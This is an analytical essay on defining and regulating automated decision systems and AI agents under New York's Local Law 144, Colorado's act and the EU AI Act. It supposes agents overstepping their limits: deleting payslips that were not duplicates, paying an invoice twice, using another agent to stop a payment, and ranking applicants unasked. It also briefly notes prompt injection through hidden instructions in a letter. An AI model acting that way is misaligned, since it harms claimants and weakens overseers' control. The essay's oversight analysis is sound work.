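New York State's comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025. The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the auditors' test complaint calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The consultants Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

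The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data they used. This is good evidence that the department checked badly, but much weaker evidence about the scope clause, because researchers had already found that all 32 companies had published an audit. The review therefore could not find missing audits, including those at companies that had wrongly decided the law did not cover them.

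The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true, but under this law we should expect a lack of evidence whether violations are rare or common. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations that nobody had complained about. Those two steps would have helped most in finding out how many employers were wrongly treating themselves as exempt.

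The department has since gained more money, more staff and a new data-analysis division. Its commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency. The law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and tells companies to inventory their automated employment tools in its November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy relies heavily on enforcing existing laws. In August, however, Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers who advise employers, still singled out the comptroller's audit as the development to know about under Local Law 144. WilmerHale's alert also lists pricing, subscriptions and hidden fees among the department's interests, and these may take up much of the new staff's time.

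### Telling a gap from a violation

New York's missing audits could be due to its law's technique list, its high threshold for influence, or the city's weak enforcement, so they don't show that function tests fail. The 23 employers that called themselves exempt could have relied on either the technique list or the threshold. Colorado's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will be a somewhat clearer test because it has a lower threshold and mostly ignores technique. But companies there will still judge for themselves whether an output influenced a decision, so outsiders may again get no information from those that decide it didn't.

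The Australian and New York studies also count different things. Bello y Villarino and colleagues started with systems and asked which ones a definition would leave out, so their count of 29 systems measures a gap in the definition, assuming full compliance. The New York researchers started with employers and looked for signs of compliance, so their figures mix employers that the law exempts with employers that ignore it. An applicant can't tell the two apart, because neither sends a notice. A regulator can pursue violations under existing law, but only legislators can close a gap in the definition.

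*Null Compliance* recommends defining the law's scope by a tool's purpose. The law would cover any tool that turns information about job seekers into a score or ranking, regardless of how the developer built it or how the employer said it used the result. The paper also recommends collecting all the audits in one public place. A scope based on purpose would include some very simple tools, such as a spreadsheet that adds up points for each applicant. A yearly independent audit is a lot to ask of a shop that uses such a tool, so a lighter duty would suit these cases better.

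Even that change wouldn't reveal an employer that has a covered tool and doesn't disclose it. The city would need something like the New South Wales inventory, in which organisations list their systems before anybody decides which ones the law covers. An employer could file a short statement naming any software that scores or ranks applicants and, if it had no audit, explaining why it thought none was necessary. An inspector could then check a random sample of those explanations.

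## AI agents and systems with no fixed purpose

An inventory of systems requires a description of what each one does. The benefits agency could describe its hand-written rules, its regression or its neural network in one line that would still be accurate a year later. Its AI agent is harder to list because the same manager can ask it to look for odd claims this week and to read job applications next week, without any change to the software.

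EU officials have not created a new category for such software. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, so the Act's existing definitions cover it, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, find that agents satisfy every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The agency's agent therefore passes the EU's technique test. It is less clear how to classify the programs an agent writes, the parts people attach to it, and the jobs they give it after buying it.

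### The script an agent leaves behind

Suppose the manager asks the agent for something cheaper than running a language model on every file. The agent goes through 2,000 old cases, tries several cut-offs and writes a 40-line script that flags anyone with four late reports, or with two late reports and an irregular income. The agency runs it every night without a model, and the script's rules happen to be the same ones that experienced staff wrote down for the oldest version of the software.

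An AI agent defined these rules, so recital 12's exclusion for rules "defined solely by natural persons" doesn't seem to apply. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition support this interpretation. Under them, an element of the definition may be present while somebody builds a system and missing once it is in use, and the exclusion for basic data processing applies only if no learning, reasoning or modelling took place at any stage. On this reading, the script is an AI system for as long as the agency uses it, even though it no longer infers anything.

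The agency could reply that Article 3(1) requires the system itself to infer, and that the script never did. The agent did the inferring, and it is a separate system that now does other work. Programs have long written other programs. A compiler turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, and nobody thinks that makes the result AI. But the agent chose the number four itself, whereas a compiler only translates what the programmer wrote.

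How much the agent chose will vary, and the answer probably varies with it.

| What the manager provided | What the agent did | Is the script an AI system in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rules | Translated them into code | Probably not |
| "Flag people who often report late" | Picked four from general knowledge | Unclear |
| 2,000 old cases | Tested cut-offs and picked the best | Probably |
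| 2,000 old cases, and approval of the result | Proposed the cut-offs | Probably, unless approving a rule counts as defining it |

All four scripts could be identical, so they could be distinguished only by a record of what the manager typed. The same problem arises with thresholds copied from a regression.

This difficulty will grow, because Nannini and colleagues already count writing, testing and deploying code among the common uses of agents. As agents write more ordinary software, the exclusion for human-written rules will apply to less of it. The Act would not cover a school's postcode macro written by a teacher, but it might cover the same macro if the teacher asked an agent to write it. The US memo M-25-21 has the same problem, which a test based on the system's function avoids.

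### A language model that reads and a rule that decides

In another version, the agent's language model reads claimants' letters and fills in a form with two facts, the number of late reports and whether income is irregular. A *rule engine*, a separate program that applies rules people wrote, then flags claimants based on the form. A claimant with two late reports writes that her shifts change every week but her pay is the same each month. The model wrongly records her income as irregular, and the rule engine applies its rules correctly and flags her.

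The agency could defend each half of the system separately. It could argue that the rule engine isn't AI because it applies rules written by people. It could then concede that the language model is AI but argue that it only extracts facts, which sounds like the narrow procedural or preparatory work that Article 6(3) exempts.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would probably defeat this defence. Where several AI systems jointly influence a decision about someone, the draft treats them as one system, so that a supplier can't escape the rules by splitting a product into parts. It treats agents that work through "linked actions" the same way. Read strictly, the opening wording covers only combinations of *AI* systems, and a hand-written rule engine isn't one. But the sentences that follow refer more loosely to components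 and modules, so the draft was probably meant to cover this arrangement.

The draft's examples suggest where the exemption for preparatory work ends. A chatbot that gives a case handler a fact from the file, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt, and so can a program that summarises medical reports, because the handler must review the information before deciding. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility is high-risk. The agency's language model resembles the exempt examples except that nobody compares its form with the letter. If an official compared them every time, the agency would have a better case for exemption, but the official would have to read every letter.

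The same draft also undermines the argument that any version that counts as AI avoids being high-risk if a case handler takes over after it flags an application. The draft lists all AI systems that flag benefit applications for investigation as high-risk even then, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension. The draft is not binding, and the European Commission invited comments on it until 23 July 2026.

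### Where a model ends and a system begins

The AI Act gives some duties to providers of general-purpose models and others to providers of systems built on them, so applying it requires distinguishing a model from a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of the official definitions derive from the OECD's.

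The OECD changed what it meant by "model". In 2019 a model was a representation of the world outside the system, and a separate part, the "operational logic", worked out what to do. A weather model fits this description because it represents the weather and leaves decisions to somebody else. The OECD merged the two parts in 2022, and by 2024 it described the model as the core component that makes inferences. The later description fits the language model in an agent, which picks the next step itself. Sun and colleagues conclude that each revision made the boundary harder to see.

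They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained weights and the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. A system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever connects the parts. Applied to the benefits agent, their test gives these results:

| Part of the agent | Model, or rest of the system? |
|---|---|
| The language model's weights | Model |
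| A small set of extra weights, trained on the agency's letters | Model |
| The standing instructions the agent receives before each task | Rest of the system |
| The case files it searches | Rest of the system |
| The hand-written rule engine | Rest of the system |
| A filter that blocks certain outputs | Depends on whether the filter has trained weights |

The test can help locate a fault. If the standing instructions tell the agent to treat any change of shift as irregular income, whoever wrote them can fix the problem quickly. If the model misreads letters in a language that was rare in its training data, the agency may need the model's developer. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a companion app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that other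 parts of the system had led the model to produce the material.

The proposal is less useful for deciding where a system ends. It counts "any additional components" as part of the system, which clearly includes the rule engine but could also include the payroll database that the agent queries, or another organisation's agent that it asks for help. The draft EU guidelines suggest a sensible approach, which is to ask which parts jointly influence the decision about the claimant. The boundary of a system then depends partly on its function.

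### One agent, two jobs

Suppose the agency's staff use the same agent to arrange meetings and to screen applicants for investigators' jobs. The AI Act imposes almost no duties for arranging meetings, but it lists screening applicants as high-risk. The Act classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider must classify the agent before it goes on sale.

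*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls reliance on a static purpose the Act's "foundational flaw", because an agent chooses its own steps and its developer can't foresee them. This criticism goes too far, because the high-risk list names tasks, such as screening job applicants, regardless of the steps used to do them. A developer can easily predict that employers will ask an agent to screen applicants, even if it can't predict which files the agent will open.

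*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers it unsettled whether a provider can avoid the list just by describing its agent as something else, since authorities might look at how people actually use the agent. Under the European Commission's fairly strict draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it "may set a high bar", because many providers openly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public administration.

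That could be expensive for a supplier with 1,000 customers, 30 of whom screen job applicants. In its section on credit scoring, the draft limits the compliance assessment to a system's high-risk purpose. If the same limit applied to agents, the supplier would have to test how its agent handles CVs but not how it handles calendars. The cost would be more reasonable, although the supplier would still have to test a model it may have bought from another company.

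A supplier might rule out hiring in all its documentation, and a manager might still type "rank these applicants". Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A small employer could in theory become responsible for technical documentation on a model it knows almost nothing about. It is unclear whether one typed sentence changes a system's intended purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article. It would be more realistic to treat the employer as a user that has broken the instructions, but some other rule would then have to protect the applicants.

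### Colorado's exclusion for conversational systems

The Colorado General Assembly dealt with general chatbots by excluding from its definition of ADMT any technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content. The exclusion applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable-use policy prohibits that use.

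Whether the exclusion applies depends on who counts as the "person" in the act's phrase "intended by a person to be used in a consequential decision". If an employer counts, the exclusion stops applying when its manager asks the chatbot to rank applicants, and the employer owes the applicants notice and the other protections. If only the supplier counts, an employer could stay outside the law by breaking the supplier's policy, which would be absurd. The broader reading is also more natural, because the act defines "developer" and uses that word elsewhere, so the drafters could have used it here if they had meant only suppliers.

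The two texts treat suppliers differently, as a few cases show.

| How the supplier presents the agent | EU draft: high-risk? | Colorado: does the exclusion survive when an employer ranks applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises it for hiring, but bans hiring in the terms | Yes | No |
| Advertises it for "any office task", and bans hiring only in the terms | Probably | Only if "a person" means the supplier |
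| Describes it everywhere as a scheduling tool, and bans hiring | No, though the employer may take on the provider's duties | Only if "a person" means the supplier |

Even on the broader reading, applicants lose information when a supplier disclaims use in hiring. A developer in Colorado owes its customers documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or otherwise supplied the technology for use in consequential decisions. A rejected applicant can ask for details such as the software's version and the kinds of data it used, but the employer has to pass on only what it receives from the developer. Applicants may therefore get the least detailed explanation when the employer uses an agent that nobody designed for hiring.

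The exclusion also probably doesn't fit agents, because it describes technology that communicates, and an agent that reorders a shortlist or rejects someone in the personnel system does more than communicate. Another exclusion covers a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. An agent with wider abilities might qualify if "solely" refers to how the individual used it in a given case, but not if it refers to everything the tool does. The first interpretation makes more sense for a general-purpose agent.

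### Influence in small steps

An agent may influence a decision without producing anything as easy to identify as a score of 0.45. In the benefits example, suppose the agent chooses which claims an investigator will open first, summarises the letters, puts five of the 12 documents at the top of the file, drafts a question to the claimant and sets a deadline for the answer. The investigator then decides whether to cut the payment.

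Each of these steps looks minor. Suppose a typical claimant has a 10 percent chance of losing money when a clerk prepares the file, and each of the agent's five steps multiplies the odds of a loss by 1.3. The odds start at 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11.

after one step: 0.11 × 1.3 = 0.14, a probability of about 13 percent

after five steps: 0.11 × 1.3^5 = 0.41, a probability of about 29 percent

A lawyer could plausibly call a rise from 10 to 13 percent trivial, but not a rise from 10 to 29 percent.

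Colorado's exclusions make it easier for an agency to assess each step separately. They cover administrative routing, routine scheduling, workflow management, and summaries for human review that contain no score or inference that materially influences the outcome. Most of the exclusions stop applying once there is material influence, so the result may depend on whether a court considers the steps together. The act refers to "an ADMT output", in the singular, but courts commonly read a singular word in a statute to include the plural. The draft EU guidelines are clearer because they treat an agent's linked actions as a whole when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. They also state that human involvement doesn't change which use a system falls under, and that a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to take part.

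Adding up the steps is still difficult in practice. The investigator may not know which documents the agent moved down the file, and the agent may choose different ones on a second run. The agency could instead have clerks prepare 200 randomly chosen files and the agent prepare another 200, then compare the investigators' decisions. With the invented figures, it would expect about 20 cuts among the clerks' files and 58 among the agent's, a gap far too large to be due to chance. This experiment would measure the influence of the whole agent, so nobody would have to argue about each step.

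It would not show which group of decisions was right. The agent might be finding overpayments that clerks miss or burying the letters that explain them. Either way, it would be influencing the outcome, which is enough for the duties to apply.

### Deleting a file is not a decision

An agent can also do harm without deciding anything about anybody. Suppose the manager asks it to free up storage, and it deletes 3,000 scanned payslips as duplicates when some of them are not. Months later, the agency questions what a claimant earned in one fortnight, and the payslip that would have cleared her is gone. Or the agent might pay a supplier's invoice twice, which leaves less money for claimants in general but harms no particular claimant.

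Function tests that list important decisions handle these cases badly. Colorado's definition of a consequential decision includes actions as well as decisions (a "decision, determination, or action"), but they must be about a consumer and relate to that person's access to something on the list. A claimant could argue that deleting her payslips meets that condition, and the agency would answer that the agent was managing storage. The definition doesn't cover the double payment, which isn't about a consumer.

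The EU's list has the same limits. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), which examines a single platform for hosting agents, predicts that the AI Act will treat agents that make financial transactions as high-risk. But Annex III covers assessments of people's creditworthiness, not ordinary payments. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is subject to data-protection law if the records concern individuals, and becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness.

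A legislature might reasonably leave these accidents to other rules. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss, so the missing payslips might breach it, and the double payment is a matter for the agency's auditors. But a single agent can cause more kinds of accident than older software could. Checking the regression's scores was enough because a wrong score was the only error it could make, whereas checking the agent requires knowing everything it has access to.

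### Rules that apply at each use

Several of these difficulties arise because the AI Act classifies a system before anyone has used it. In *The ADM moment*, an article the privacy association IAPP published on 30 November 2026, privacy counsel Kyoungsic Min argues that privacy law will therefore govern agents better than AI law can. Min describes AI acts as static rules that control entry to the market. Privacy law applies every time somebody processes personal data, so it can still apply when an agent moves from one job to the next.

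The argument works well for the agent with two jobs. When the manager types "rank these applicants", the employer starts using personal data for a new purpose, and the GDPR requires it to have a legal basis and to tell the applicants, whatever the supplier intended. UK regulators have also begun with data protection. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published early thinking on agents in January 2026, and Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists the risks the ICO considers. Organisations may define the purpose of an agent's data use too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks, and an agent may process more data than it needs. An agent looking for late reports in a claimant's file might also read a letter about her divorce.

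These are not yet detailed rules. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the January report isn't formal guidance. In May, the ICO (2026) included dedicated guidance on agents in its plans for 2026/27. Consumer law also imposes duties at the point of use. TechRound (2026) reports that in March, Britain's competition authority published compliance guidance for traders that deploy agents.

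Privacy law also has gaps. It doesn't cover the double payment if the supplier is a company and the invoice names nobody. It covers the five small steps, since they use personal data, but its special protection against automated decisions is hard to invoke when an investigator makes the final choice. Its duties also fall mainly on the organisation using the data, which can't test a language model nearly as well as the company that trained it. Min's contrast is also a little too sharp, because the AI Act has duties for deployers and requires monitoring after sale, and Colorado's AI act ties most of its duties to decisions rather than product launches.

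Min also argues that AI laws and privacy rules involve people for different reasons. AI laws provide for human oversight partly because systems make mistakes, so the case for oversight weakens as AI becomes more accurate than the people checking it. The privacy rules on automated decisions are based on self-determination, which accuracy doesn't affect. Suppose the agent is wrong about 2 claimants in 100, and reviewers who change its conclusions are wrong about 4. If accuracy were the only reason for the reviews, the agency should stop them. On Min's view, a claimant could still insist that a person consider her case.

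This is a good reason to keep a right to human review, but it doesn't show that oversight under AI law will lose its purpose. An average error rate of 2 in 100 can hide a much higher rate for people with unusual circumstances, and somebody has to look for them. Overseers also watch for actions that nobody asked for, such as deleting the payslips, which an agent could do even if it were more accurate than any investigator about overpayments.

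### Duties attached to permissions, autonomy and actions

Some proposals would attach duties to what an agent can do. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people those actions affect, and very little on its architecture, because most agents have similar architectures. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also mention an OECD typology, published in February 2026, that sorts agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, field and scale of impact.

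The AI Act already uses autonomy in one place. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive when officials designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. That rule binds the model's developer. For the organisation that uses an agent, permissions are probably a better trigger, since an administrator has to grant them and can print out the list. A scheme for the benefits agent might look like this:

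| Permission | What could go wrong | A duty that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Read case files | It reads more than it needs | A record of every file it opens |
| Add a claim to the investigators' list | The wrong person faces an investigation | Notice, reasons and an appeal |
| Write to claimants | Somebody gets a false demand for money | Approval of each new type of letter |
| Change or stop a payment | A family can't pay its rent | Approval by a person every time |
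| Delete records | Evidence disappears | A backup and a waiting period |
| Write programs that keep running | The agency follows rules nobody chose | A register of programs and who approved them |

Such a scheme would not need to mention AI. A duty attached to the power to take money from bank accounts would have covered Revenue NSW's garnishee orders, which technique tests and many function tests miss. The script that the benefits agent wrote would need permission to add names to the investigators' list, so the duty would still apply to the script after the agent was no longer involved.

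The permissions must restrict what the agent is able to do. An instruction not to delete records doesn't do this, because a language model may misunderstand it or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a letter. Nannini and colleagues want the limits enforced outside the model. In the agency's case, the database would reject any deletion request from the agent.

Even then, an agent can sometimes do more than its list of permissions suggests. An agent that is only allowed to read files and write summaries has no dangerous permission, yet its summaries could contribute to the rise from 10 to 29 percent. An agent that can only send email can ask a clerk, or another agent, to stop a payment. Permissions are a good basis for duties about accidents and irreversible actions, but a legislature would still need a function test for influence on decisions.

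Autonomy is harder to use as a trigger, because organisations can lower it on paper. If a law applied only to agents that act without approval, the agency could make somebody approve every step. Suppose the agent handles 400 claims a week, takes 12 steps on each, and needs ten seconds of attention for every approval:

400 × 12 × 10 seconds = 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours a week

Someone who approves 4,800 steps a week will soon stop reading them. If the agency asked for approval only when the agent was about to change a payment, perhaps 15 times a week, the same person could spend almost an hour on each.

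Oversight duties can also apply to an agent's actions as they happen. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* proposes that every hosted agent should have a log of its actions that nobody can alter and a way to pass problems to a human, with stricter optional tiers for regulated industries. This is a design proposal, and its evidence comes from one platform. Keeping a log takes little extra work because the software already generates most of it, but a permanent record of every file an agent opened is a large store of personal data. Providing a human contact is easy until many agents report problems at once.

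Logs matter most for agents that change with use. An agent that remembers earlier cases may treat a claim in June differently from an identical one in January, even though nobody has updated it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. An agency therefore has reason to switch off the agent's memory or record what it has learned.

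A log that includes the manager's instructions would also make a function test easier to apply. The instruction "Rank these applicants" is better evidence of an agent's purpose than a supplier's brochure, and it is available before the agent acts. A law could make the duties begin with that instruction, so that the same agent would bring no duties while arranging meetings but all of them once it was told to rank applicants. Some instructions would be too vague for this. If a manager types "deal with my inbox" and the inbox contains 40 job applications, the agent may rank them without being asked, and this would show only in the record of its actions.
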